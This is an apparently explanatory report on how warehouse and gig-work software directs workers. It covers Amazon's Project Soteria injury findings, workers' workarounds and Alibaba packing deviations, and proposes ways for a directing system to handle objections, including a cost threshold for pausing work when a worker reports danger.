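### What happened when Amazon paused the penalties

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring workers' rates and, two weeks later, stopped its automatic write-ups for slow work. It also allowed unlimited unpaid time off until 1 May. Injuries in its warehouses fell 40 per cent below their 2019 level. An internal team called Project Soteria tried to find out why by testing 42 possible factors in data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

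The Soteria team concluded that the pause in speed-related discipline had contributed to the fall in injuries. At some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after her first write-up for working too slowly, and the team suspected that stress and the fear of dismissal were responsible. Workers spent more time idle once nobody was monitoring their rates, and the team thought this had let them break up long stretches of fast work. The team also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off cut a full-time worker's likelihood of reporting an injury by 15 per cent.

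The team asked to keep the pause while it continued studying the effect, and to try more flexible time off at a few sites. Senior leaders refused both requests and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or causing late deliveries. Amazon resumed speed-related discipline in October 2020 but adopted a smaller proposal from Soteria, making only the slowest 3 per cent of workers subject to discipline. It later returned to 5 per cent.

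The Soteria team kept proposing changes. In a 2021 trial at a warehouse in Washington state, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job, and injuries to muscles and joints fell by half. The picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour, then rose above 300. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the scheme permanent. The team also suggested a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brought each new set of shelves to a worker, which would have slowed the work.

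Amazon then had another internal team, Core AI, check Soteria's analysis. Core AI found that people who worked faster had fewer injuries, and suggested that some slow workers were inherently more likely to get hurt, a quality it called "frailty". It advised against the trial of slower robots, and Amazon dropped the plan. The company's lawyers have since cited Core AI's work as proof that Soteria was flawed. A member of the Core AI team testified in 2023 that Soteria had failed to control for other causes, and rejected its conclusion that the pause in discipline had reduced injuries.

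His criticism has some merit. The pause coincided with the pandemic and the extra time off, and a worker who is already in pain may slow down, get a write-up and only then report the injury. That sequence would make write-ups look more dangerous than they are. But the same possibility also undermines Core AI's finding. The team couldn't follow individual workers over time, so it couldn't tell whether working slowly led to injuries or resulted from them. It also lacked data on the targets, and acknowledged that a high target might make people rush.

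Neither team counted objections, so the Amazon studies are only indirect evidence that penalties keep workers quiet. The interviews are more direct. One employee, whose job was to recommend ways to prevent injuries across a region, told warehouse leaders that the volume and pace of work were a hazard. He recalled that they laughed and said "we don't talk about that". A picker who is being timed has even less reason to expect leaders to listen.

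### Disagreement that leaves no record

A worker who dislikes an instruction but is afraid to object can often find a way around it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how workers in Amazon's fulfilment centres do this. Cheon spent two years following three online communities run by the workers, and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 American states, for an average of 81 minutes each. Many others refused, citing nondisclosure agreements or exhaustion, or didn't believe she was independent of Amazon.

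The interviewees described "tricks" for keeping their numbers up. In one, a picker whose route is too spread out logs out of her scanner and waits five minutes. The software treats the route as abandoned and assigns it to someone else, and she will probably get a better one when she logs back in. She has in effect successfully objected to the route, but the software doesn't record why, so a colleague gets the same bad route and nobody has any reason to fix it.

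Other tricks also make the data less accurate. One worker printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them from her cart instead of walking to each location. Another scanned a single book ten times before shelving ten copies, which made him look faster. Pickers left a menu open on the screen while they went to the toilet, because the software doesn't count that time. Friends scanned an item at each other's stations so that the gap between scans didn't grow long enough to attract attention. A false location could be dangerous when a deployer is trying to clear everyone out of an aisle with a damaged rack.

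Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers competed to beat their quotas. The games made dull work bearable and gave workers a feeling of control, but they also helped the employer get more work out of them. Most of the warehouse tricks also serve management's interest in high productivity figures, so the researchers doubt that Amazon will bother to stop them. The sample of sixteen people, recruited from forums where workers swap advice, is too small and selective to establish how common the tricks are, but the study does show how a dashboard could look good while workers disagree with their instructions.

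The interviews also suggest that objecting openly is safer for some workers than for others. When the software wrongly recorded that one woman had taken an hour-long break, her managers accepted her explanation, and she felt lucky to be on good terms with them. Another worker said managers sometimes blamed him for idle time that wasn't his fault. A new employee, or one the manager dislikes, has more to lose by stopping to object.

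Ride-hail drivers have no manager nearby, but they too make their own adjustments. Lindsey Cameron, a Wharton professor who studies them, told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the app more than a hundred times. She sees each interaction as consent to the system, because it offers the driver a small but real choice. Some drivers follow every suggestion, hoping it will pay. Others switch the app off and on, move to a busier area or decline several rides in a row to push up the price. Both approaches keep them driving, which is what the company wants.

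Cameron calls this a "good bad job." Most drivers enjoy it or prefer it to their alternatives, which makes its structural problems easier to overlook. *Selling the Self* (2025) similarly argues that games and the language of self-marketing help platform workers feel like independent entrepreneurs while the platform's control over them grows. A driver who sees handling a bad route as her own business decision may take another one without telling the platform that its route was wrong.

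Workers keep that freedom only as long as the app allows it. The Domino's drivers whose app can lock them out after too many low scores have a strong reason to drive in whatever way raises their scores. Cameron objects to letting an algorithm dismiss someone for missing a quota, and recommends human involvement and an appeals process. In Enriquez and Anttila's interviews, the American gig workers who felt a little more in control than in their earlier jobs were those whom a platform had never deactivated.

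### When silence means satisfaction

Some workers are quiet because they think the software treats them fairly. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on perceived fairness in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. For 15 days, half of the pickers received their lists from a person. The other half scanned a barcode to get theirs from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, but the same rule set the lists for both groups. Workers who believed that an algorithm assigned their lists rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and picked 15.6 to 17.9 per cent more efficiently.

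The experiment involved only 50 workers, all paid by the hour, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, but they completed nearly 4,500 lists of about 20 items each. A similar experiment with other workers gave similar results. Productivity rose most among the workers who cared most about fairness, which makes sense if they suspected human distributors of having favourites.

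The comparison didn't include objections or pace targets, so the result doesn't show that workers under a strict timer would be equally content. In McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, Bai attributes the effect to workers' belief that the process is fair, whatever the actual assignments are like. A picker who trusts the algorithm for that reason might be slower to notice when it sends her down a blocked aisle, which would be a problem for a system that relies on workers to correct it.

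Other experiments on AI management have had mixed results. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) cites some that found lower motivation, because people doubted that software could judge them with respect or empathy, and others that found higher productivity, particularly among workers who valued consistency or expected a human manager to be biased. The paper itself found that AI-managed workers tolerated lower pay without losing motivation, so workers who don't complain may still be accepting a worse deal.

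Couriers seem to value having some say. *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker* (Chan, Kyung and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised field experiment with one of Asia's largest unions of delivery riders. Riders worked with an algorithm that dispatched orders and left them no choice, an algorithm that recommended a list of orders to choose from, or no algorithm. According to Kyung's summary, riders who chose from a list took longer over deliveries than those with no choice, but made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also felt more skilled and autonomous than riders in either of the other groups. The summary gives no sample size or effect sizes, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

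But choosing orders while riding a motorbike can be dangerous. Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Trust under Pressure*, studied Baedal Minjok, South Korea's largest food-delivery platform, where riders used to pick their own orders and were often distracted by it. When the platform introduced optional AI dispatch, the accident rate of riders who adopted it fell by 60 per cent, with a larger effect among the less experienced. Because riders chose whether to use it, the estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between adopters and other riders.

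Riders who had an accident while using AI dispatch were less likely to use it afterwards, unless they already had a lot of experience with it. They could express their doubts by switching it off. In a column for Asia Business Daily, *Baedal Minjok's AI Dispatch System Ensuring Rider Autonomy*, Kyung praises that option and reports complaints that the software doesn't always recommend the best route. Riders can avoid a bad recommendation without a penalty by switching the software off, but the platform can't tell from this which recommendation was bad.

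A low number of objections is therefore hard to interpret. Workers may be afraid to object, they may be working around instructions, or they may be satisfied. A deployer can learn more by making it easier and safer to object, then seeing whether reports of real hazards increase. If they do, at least some of the earlier silence came from the difficulty or risk of speaking up.

### Making an objection cost less

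Pausing the timer for reports of danger helps a deployer comply with the quota laws, but the software should pause it for any objection, until the picker has a workable instruction. It should also leave that time out when it calculates her rate. Suppose her target is 280 items an hour and she picks 270 in an hour that includes a four-minute report. Her rate is 270 if the software counts the full hour, which misses the target, but about 289 if it counts only the 56 minutes when she could work, which meets it. If the software only froze the timer on her screen and still required 280 items by the end of the hour, she would have to rush to catch up.

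Warehouse software can already make allowances like this. One worker Cheon and Erickson interviewed enters a labour code when she trains colleagues, so that the time doesn't look idle. A directing system could automatically apply a code for "reporting a problem", so the picker wouldn't have to defend the gap to a manager a week later.

Amazon's 2020 pause comes closest to testing this measure, but it removed the penalty for all slow work, and the company measured injuries rather than objections. Another Amazon study, Project Elderwand, shows that the mechanism needs testing too. The team calculated that pickers should make no more than 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to limit back injuries, when the average was 2,398. It proposed software that would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast and tell them to take a break. Amazon ran a small trial. Its lawyers told the Senate HELP Committee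 that the tool didn't work effectively, and an Amazon witness had earlier testified that it couldn't enforce the limit.

Some workers will use a free pause to rest, as the trick with the menu screen suggests. The deployer can limit the lost time by giving the picker another item as soon as one is available and by having someone check the aisle. A supervisor who finds no pallet there has reason to doubt the report, but punishing the picker would teach everyone nearby to keep quiet. Some extra rest may also be worth the lost time, since Soteria's team thought that idle time had helped reduce injuries.

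Stopping the clock won't be enough if a picker's objection counts against her elsewhere. When Amazon paused write-ups for speed, Soteria's team noticed that managers issued more of them for behaviour, attendance and safety. Similarly, if a deployer removes objections from the speed score, a frequent objector could still get a reputation for a bad attitude. So records of objections should stay out of every score and ranking, and managers who decide on discipline or shifts shouldn't see a tally for each worker. The supervisor needs to know who is standing at the pallet right now, and safety staff need the place, the time and what she said, but neither needs a ranking of workers by how often they object. The picker should be able to see her own reports in case she has to prove she made them. Soteria's observation is a reason to keep these records separate, but it doesn't show whether doing so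 makes workers speak up.

Objecting should also take as little effort as obeying. On a headset, the picker could say "blocked", "heavy" or "unsafe", and on a scanner she could press one button. The system can ask for details once she is out of the way. Workers who log out for five minutes to escape a bad route would have good reason to use a "bad route" command that took a second, and the deployer would learn why they objected. Cheon and Erickson didn't test such a command, so the idea that workers would use it is an inference from what they already do. Chan and colleagues tested letting riders choose from a list, which makes it easy to turn down an order without arguing, but their test provides little evidence about objecting to an instruction partway through a job. For riders, a spoken word is probably safer than a menu, given what Karamshetty and colleagues found about distraction.

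Finally, the picker should hear what happened to her report. "Aisle fourteen is clear, thanks" would be enough for the pallet. If the supervisor decides that a rack is safe after all, the picker should hear who checked it and what they found. Without an answer, she can't tell whether anyone read her report, and she may not spend four minutes on the next one.

Riders in South Korea got an answer of this kind through their union. Asia Business Daily's *Baemin Abolishes "Roadrunner" Schedule Request Feature* reports that in April 2026 the delivery company behind Baedal Minjok met the head of the riders' union and told him it had fully accepted the union's opinion. The company said it would leave a scheduling feature out of its new app and consult riders while testing the rest. This shows that a platform can change its software in response to objections and tell workers it has done so. But it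 was a negotiation over one feature, and doesn't test whether replying to individual reports leads to more reports. A courier with a complaint about a single turn has no union leader to take it to the chief executive, so the reply has to come through the app.

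## Working out what an objection means

If it is easy for a picker to object, she will more often say things like "I can't do that one." She might mean that the rack is about to collapse, that a pallet is in the way, that she misheard a number and went to the wrong aisle, or that she needs a rest from lifting cases of water. Each meaning calls for a different response. A system that misinterprets her may call a supervisor when she is only in the wrong aisle, or offer a rest break when she is reporting a damaged rack.

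### Sorting objections into six kinds

Most objections to a single instruction fall into six kinds. For each kind, the system needs one question to ask whose answer will change what it does next, and a way to check that answer through a record, a sensor or a person.

| Kind | What the picker might say | What the system should ask | What could check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | "That rack's bent. I'm not going up." | "Could anyone get hurt there right now?" | Forklift impact log, aisle camera, someone sent to look |
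| Impossibility | "Aisle fourteen's blocked." | "Can you reach the slot from the other end?" | Other pickers' stalls in the same aisle, aisle camera |
| Better method | "I should get the tins before the crisps." | "What would you do instead?" | The route recalculated her way, damage records for crushed items |
| Misunderstanding | "There's no slot twenty-six here." | "What number is on the label in front of you?" | Check digits, location of her last scan |
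| Effort or preference | "Not another case of water." | "Would it help to do this one later?" | Item weight, total weight she has lifted this shift |
| Legal or moral concern | "These are out of date. I'm not sending them." | "What would be wrong with sending them?" | Date on the package, recall notices, the deployer's written policy |

The system should consider danger first, because missing it could do the most harm. If the worker's words could refer to a danger, the system should pause the task and ask whether anyone could get hurt. "It's too heavy" might be a complaint about effort, or it might mean that a case weighs forty kilograms and needs two people to lift it. The recorded weight would help the system tell which she means, provided someone entered it correctly.

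The system next checks for a misunderstanding, because that is quick to rule out. The picker already reads check digits aloud, so the system can find out that she is in aisle fifteen without suggesting that she is being difficult. It can then ask about obstacles, better methods and legal or moral concerns.

The system should consider effort or preference last when interpreting an objection, and only if the worker says that this is the problem. If the system can't confirm that an aisle is blocked, that doesn't show that the worker is tired or lazy. It also shouldn't try to judge this from her tone of voice, which European law largely forbids.

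Some objections are of two kinds at once. A picker who wants to do the low shelves first may have found a route that is both quicker and easier on her back, so one change would address both concerns. Legal and moral concerns are harder to resolve, because a record can often establish the facts without settling what to do. The date on a package is easy to read, but someone with the authority has to decide whether food one day past its best-before date should go out.

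The check also has to be independent of the instruction. Suppose the picker reports an empty slot and the software looks up its stock count, which shows twelve items. The software sent her there because of that count, so looking at it again adds no evidence, but a photograph of the slot or a colleague's visit would. Similarly, an impact log with no entry for the rack doesn't show that the rack is sound, since the forklift's sensor may have missed the collision.

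A language model could ask these questions in ordinary speech, but it might settle too quickly on a plausible reading of a vague remark. If it repeats its interpretation in a few words, such as "slot twenty-six, pallet in the way?", the picker can correct it. A scanner can offer the six kinds of objection as a short menu after she has pressed the objection button and moved clear.

This scheme is a proposal, and a deployer would have to test it on what workers actually say. Much better evidence supports one of its distinctions, between workers who have information the software lacks and workers who find an instruction hard to carry out.

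### The packers who changed the box

In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, so that as little space as possible is wasted. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and divided the departures into two types.

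In an information deviation, the packer knows more than the algorithm and has a better solution. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) explain in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that Alibaba's algorithm ignored whether items could fold or compress. A packer holding a padded jacket could see that it would fit in a smaller box than the one shown on the screen.

In a complexity deviation, the packer is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), an article from Zhang's university, gives the example of orders with many items or unusual shapes. There may be only one way to fit eleven awkwardly shaped objects into the prescribed box, and a packer who can't find it will use a larger box.

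The direction of the switch is therefore the main clue to the type. If the order fits into a smaller box, the algorithm overestimated how much room the order needed. A switch to a larger box is much weaker evidence of an error, because almost any order will fit into a larger box. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet offer as a hypothesis that packers made these switches to save themselves effort. That explanation would be wrong for any order whose recorded dimensions were too small, since the packer would then have had better information than the algorithm.

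Sun and colleagues found that deviations increased packing time overall, even though some were improvements. One reason is that the two types weren't equally common. Packers typically switched to a larger box, according to another abstract of the study (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022). A packer may also have spent time on the first box before giving up on it. *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (2021) models a packer who misjudges an order, is left with products that don't fit, and must then start a second box or repack everything into a bigger one. This extra work is a likely source of the delay, though the model isn't evidence about Alibaba.

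Switching to a smaller box mainly saves cardboard and truck space, and may save little time. Suppose that 80 of every 100 deviations are to a larger box and lose 30 seconds each, while the other 20 are to a smaller box and save 10 seconds each. The average deviation then loses 22 seconds. A manager who saw only that average might forbid all switching, including the 20 switches that save time.

### Changing the instruction before anyone objects

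Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which orders packers would move to a larger box, and their new algorithm prescribed a larger box for those orders from the start. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, it targeted orders with a predicted chance of override above 50 per cent.

From 27 August to 9 September 2018, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. The experiment involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. On the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The abstract under Van Mieghem's name puts the switching rates at 30.1 and 24.5 per cent, a nearly identical drop.

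The sample was large and the assignment random, so the new algorithm very probably saved time, but it's less clear how. Under the original algorithm, packers moved only 29.5 per cent of the targeted orders to a larger box, so most would have gone into the smaller box without a switch. The new algorithm prescribed more room for them anyway. A roomier box is probably quicker to fill even for a packer who would have managed with the smaller one, so some of the 4.5 per cent time saving may not come from avoiding switches. Miller reports that the extra box material may cost more but that fewer delays outweigh this, with possible savings of more than $2.6 million a year.

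The best instruction therefore depends on what people will do when they receive it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet express this as a formula:

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice

Most algorithms choose the recommendation that would be best if people always followed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, in some sequences of decisions, people who depart from the recommendations even rarely can get far worse results than if they had always followed them or had kept to their usual practice. This happens because a plan can depend on people completing every step.

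Suppose a tight box takes 40 seconds to pack if all goes well and 90 if the packer gives up and switches, while a larger box always takes 50. If the chance of a switch is *p*, the tight box takes 40 + 50*p* seconds on average, so it is slower than the larger box whenever *p* is above 20 per cent. With these invented times, the larger box would be the better instruction for orders that packers switch 29.5 per cent of the time.

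A directing system could do the same for other objections about effort, such as by sending two people to an item that pickers often struggle to lift. But it needs a different remedy when the worker has better information. Alibaba's new algorithm targeted only switches to larger boxes, so it did not use what packers knew about jackets, which is that they fold. Recording that fact would improve the instruction for everyone who packs one.

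### When an override is right

An override by an experienced person is weak evidence that the software was wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail decisions, found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. The percentages don't carry over to warehouse work, because a judge has to predict what a defendant will do, while a picker can look at the pallet. Still, the result suggests checking what an objector knows before accepting or dismissing the objection.

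It helps to check whether the software has much data on the matter in dispute. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode a forecasting tool 71 per cent of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8 per cent. But their overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, probably because the tool had little sales history for them. By the same reasoning, a picker's view should be more informative in an aisle that the company rearranged last night than in one that hundreds of people have walked this month.

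### Amazon managers and the staffing software

Citing internal documents and Slack messages, Business Insider reported in July 2026 that managers in some Amazon warehouses were bypassing software that decides where staff should work. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes the report in detail, and Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) reproduces some of the English quotations. One of the tools, Full Facility Load Balancing, reviews staffing levels every few minutes and suggests whom to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Amazon's documents projected that it could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year.

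The managers objected for different reasons. One wrote that automatic staffing changes were making packages circle the building instead of going through the first time. Amazon could check that within an hour from scan records, which would show the same package passing the same point twice. Others complained that workers couldn't receive new tasks while two systems synchronised. This is a case of impossibility, and it would show up in the timestamps. Managers also thought the software cut staff too readily when package volume dipped briefly. Amazon could test that by comparing each recommended cut with the volume half an hour later.

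Another manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, was much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67 and under five feet tall. The manager may know this from working with both of them, or may be guessing from their age and size. Henry's and Henrietta's work records would be a fairer test than either the manager's impression or a staffing plan that treats them as interchangeable.

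Some overrides look more like preference. Managers wanted to keep extra people in their own areas to protect productivity, and IT之家 reports that Amazon's documents describe some sites editing time records to hide hours. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* also mentions "loopholes" for adding staff hours. A manager who does this may be right that the area needs more people, but has a motive to say so even if it doesn't.

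Soon after Amazon first tested mandatory staffing controls, a manager asked for them to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended them within minutes, which was a sensible response to a possible emergency. But the manager who asked could have chosen one of six reasons in a few seconds, and the engineers would then have known what to look for right away.

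Amazon instead concluded that recommendations weren't enough without enforcement, and that it couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy while managers kept changing the results. One planning document reads, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Amazon has a fair point about measurement. If the software recommends nine people and a manager keeps twelve, nobody learns whether nine would have coped. But Amazon could find out by following the recommendation on randomly chosen shifts, except in emergencies, and comparing the backlogs. Its measures of success for 2026 also included fewer manual interventions, a number that would fall if managers gave up objecting, even if the software was no better.

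Amazon said the story's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the messages came from a few managers in a channel meant for feedback on the pilot. The messages therefore show what kinds of objection came up, but not how common each was or how often the managers were right. They also concern managers moving staff around a building, not workers receiving their next step.

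### What managers in Peru knew about their staff

The question about Henry and Henrietta was about who is good at what, and software often has little data on that. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on how much this knowledge matters. It took place at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare cases against companies under strict deadlines.

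In 2023, an algorithm drew up case lists for all the analysts, based on each case's complexity, deadline and likely duration. OEFA gave 56 analysts these lists. For another 39, it erased the algorithm's assignments and had managers hand out the cases as they saw fit. The 1,405 cases were similar in difficulty and urgency across the two groups.

Analysts whose managers chose their cases finished 40.4 per cent of them by the end of the year. Assignment by algorithm reduced this by about 5 percentage points but made no detectable difference to fines, or to how often companies appealed and won. The evidence for the drop in completion is moderate. When Ferreira and Cermeño León repeatedly reshuffled which analysts counted as having the algorithm's lists, a gap this large appeared by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Without adjusting for differences among cases and analysts, the drop was 4.3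 points and not statistically significant.

Their explanation is that managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts and that the algorithm broke this link. Managers knew from daily contact who wrote well, who knew an industry and who was reliable under pressure, and none of this was in the agency's data. The algorithm was also unusually handicapped because 34 of the analysts hadn't been hired when it made the lists. But if matching were the whole explanation, the loss should have been greater for some combinations of analyst and case, and the study found no significant differences of that kind. The algorithm also evened out workloads, which may have slowed the faster analysts. And the managers had fewer people to assign work to than normal, so they may have chosen more carefully than usual.

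The experiment also tested suggested completion dates, which analysts saw for randomly chosen cases and were free to ignore. These dates increased timely completion by about 4 points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned. The software seems to have helped when it added information to a manager's judgement but hurt when it replaced that judgement.

This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment with Alibaba's pickers. In that experiment, only the pickers' beliefs about who assigned the work differed, whereas the Peruvian algorithm changed who did what. Warehouse workers also know things about each other, though their picks take seconds and legal cases take months. If a picker says "give that one to Dan, he's trained on the lift," she is proposing a better method, and the system can check it against Dan's training record.

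### Learning from deviations that nobody explains

When the Alibaba packers switched boxes, they were in effect objecting without saying so. At a rate of 5.8 per cent, they would have switched boxes for about 45,000 of the 782,360 packages in the experiment, or 60 per worker in two weeks. Pickers who are afraid of losing time will also keep many objections to themselves, but the software still receives signs of their disagreement, such as a skipped stop, a detour, a logout in the same aisle as the day before or a long gap before a confirmation.

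One skipped stop means little, but repeated skips at the same slot can reveal an error. Suppose that pickers in a warehouse with 50,000 slots skip 2 per cent of stops on average. If they skip slot 26 on 2 of its last 20 visits, that's no reason for alarm, since about 3,000 slots would be skipped at least that often by chance. If they skip it on 6 of 20 visits, the chance of a given slot being skipped that often by luck is about 1 in 500,000. Even across all 50,000 slots, the chance of it happening to any of them is only about 1 in 10.

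This calculation assumes that the skips are independent. Six skips by one person may be due to a sore shoulder or a faulty headset, so the system should count how many different workers deviated. It can use temporary codes instead of names to avoid building up a tally of objectors.

What the deviations have in common suggests where the error is:

- If different workers avoid the same place, the map is probably wrong or something is blocking the way.
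- If they have trouble with the same product wherever it is stored, its recorded weight or dimensions are the likelier fault.
- Trouble in one aisle at the same hour each day could be congestion from deliveries.
- Deviations that begin all over the building on the morning of a software update point to the update.

The system can then wait until the next worker who passes is between picks and ask her a short question, such as "Is aisle fourteen clear?" Her answer gives it a reason for the skips, which it can't get from the skips alone. It should ask only occasionally, and the time she spends answering should not count against her.

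Once someone has confirmed an error, the system should correct it for everyone. Suppose the company has put up a partition, and slot twenty-six can now be reached only from the north end of aisle fourteen, but the map still shows the southern entrance. Pickers have been walking round without reporting it. The system should correct both the map and the expected walking time, or the pace target will still be based on the old distance. The deployer should also recalculate the rates of pickers who missed their targets because of the detour and withdraw any warnings that followed. In the case of the courier whose app allowed too little time for a steep climb, the system should lengthen the estimate for every cyclist on that hill.

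A correction for a temporary problem should expire. If the software closes aisle fourteen because of the pallet, nobody goes there, so it receives no data showing that someone has cleared the pallet. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a similar trap in theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan, where a decision-maker sees how well a machine performs only after choosing to act, and so may keep overruling it indefinitely. When the system closes the aisle, it should also schedule a check. If a rack is damaged, a person has to inspect it before anyone returns, however much time has passed.

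The system also shouldn't copy whatever most workers do. Some deviations, like scanning printed barcodes from a cart, are only tricks for beating the timer. Others are real shortcuts but dangerous. If a dozen pickers cut across a forklift lane to reach slot twenty-six, the official route is probably too long for the time they have. The deployer should give them more time or open a safer path, and should not add the forklift lane to the map as a route.

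## When the AI should give way

A directing system often has to answer an objection before anyone can find out who is right. Suppose a warehouse picker stops in front of a rack and says into her headset that it doesn't look safe. The impact log has no record of a collision, and the nearest supervisor is five minutes away. The system can withdraw the instruction, which is a mistake if the rack is safe, or repeat it, which is a mistake if the rack is dangerous. If both mistakes would do equal harm, the system should side with whoever is more likely to be right. But when the objection is about danger, wrongly repeating the instruction could do so much more harm that the system should usually give way even to a worker who is probably wrong.

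### A threshold for danger

Let *p* be the chance that the worker is right about the danger, *c* the cost of pausing while someone checks, and *H* the average harm if she is right and the work goes ahead anyway. Pausing costs *c* whether or not she is right. Going ahead costs nothing if she is wrong and *H* if she is right, or *pH* on average. Pausing is therefore cheaper when *pH* is greater than *c*:

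pause when *p* > *c* / *H*

Meteorologists use the same rule to decide when a forecast justifies a warning. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose $10 of work by running to the hillside, answering the boy's call costs $60. A wolf that takes three $200 sheep costs $600. The boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though up to 90 per cent of his calls could then be false alarms.

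These warehouse figures are invented to illustrate the rule. One instruction in 500 is hazardous, and workers object to 60 per cent of hazardous instructions and 2 per cent of safe ones. Of 100,000 instructions, 200 are hazardous, and workers object to 120 of those and to 1,996 of the 99,800 safe ones. The workers are right in 120 of 2,116 objections, so *p* is about 5.7 per cent.

Suppose a pause costs $5 in lost time and *H* is $400, for example a one-in-a-hundred chance of an injury costing $40,000. The threshold is 5/400, or 1.25 per cent. The system should pause even though about 94 per cent of these objections are mistaken, because going ahead would cost about $23 on average, compared with $5 for pausing.

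One worker's objection is weak evidence, but it is enough to change the decision. Before she speaks, the chance of a hazard is 0.2 per cent, which doesn't justify a pause. Her objection raises it to 5.7 per cent. If she instead looks at the rack and says nothing, the chance falls to about 0.08 per cent.

*H* should include the worker's losses, such as pain and lost earnings, even though they don't appear in the deployer's accounts. If a deployer counted only what an injury costs the business, and that reduced *H* to $40, the threshold would rise to 12.5 per cent and the same objection would no longer justify a pause.

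### Estimating how often workers are right

The deployer also needs a figure for *p*, and official statistics on work refusals are a poor source. A Canadian official, whose remarks to Parliament appear on openparliament.ca, said that 80 per cent of refusals over ten years had turned out to involve no danger. That would make *p* 20 per cent, far above the illustrative threshold, but workers probably reserve formal refusals for stronger cases than they would raise in a remark to a headset. The government also changed the legal definition of danger after citing the figure. The new definition, in force since October 2014 and given in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Right to refuse dangerous work*, covers any threat to life or health that is imminent or serious.

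According to another official remark on openparliament.ca, a refusal could still be legitimate after a finding of no danger. A worker can have good reason to fear that a rack is unsafe even if it turns out to be sound.

Figures from Ontario in 2020 would lead to the opposite decision. HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met* says the province received almost 300 notices of work refusals early in the pandemic and upheld only one related to COVID-19. That would put *p* at about 0.3 per cent, and a deployer using it with the 1.25 per cent threshold would ignore every such objection. However, employers and workers often settle a concern before an inspector issues any order, so the official count misses cases where the worker was right and the employer fixed the hazard. A deployer should instead record what each check found and whether it led to any change.

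The system also learns nothing about *p* from objections that it overrules and nobody checks. A deployer that starts with a low estimate of *p* could keep it indefinitely, because the data would show that a worker was right only if the worker got hurt.

### When workers object too often

Some workers will cite danger to refuse a task they object to for other reasons. OHS Insider's *Work refusals* describes two workers at Midtown Meats who refused a task on safety grounds. Their supervisor concluded that they wanted to avoid a colleague they disliked, and suspended each of them for a day. A labour arbitrator upheld the suspensions.

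Suppose workers in the illustrative warehouse learn that objecting gets them a rest, and begin objecting to 10 per cent of safe instructions. They now make 9,980 unfounded objections alongside the 120 sound ones, and *p* falls to about 1.2 per cent, just under the threshold. A system following the rule would stop pausing for any objection, including the 120 sound ones. This would save only about 25 cents per objection, because a pause costs $5 and going ahead costs an average of $4.75.

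The deployer could make the check cheaper by having a supervisor look at the rack through an aisle camera, or at a photograph the picker takes from a safe distance. That might cut the cost to $1 and the threshold to 0.25 per cent. Workers could then object to nearly half of all safe instructions before the pauses cost more than they saved.

The deployer could instead punish objections that turn out to be unfounded. This would deter false reports but also some true ones, because a worker who sees a bent upright can't be sure that whoever checks it will agree with her. Suppose that with penalties, workers again object to only 2 per cent of safe instructions, but also to only 30 per cent of hazardous ones, down from 60. The table compares the results for 100,000 instructions.

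| Situation | Sound objections | Unfounded objections | Cost of pauses | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few unfounded objections, $5 pause | 120 | 1,996 | $10,580 | $48,000 | $37,420 |
| Many unfounded objections, $5 pause | 120 | 9,980 | $50,500 | $48,000 | −$2,500 |
| Many unfounded objections, $1 check | 120 | 9,980 | $10,100 | $48,000 | $37,900 |
| Penalties, $5 pause | 60 | 1,996 | $10,280 | $24,000 | $13,720 |

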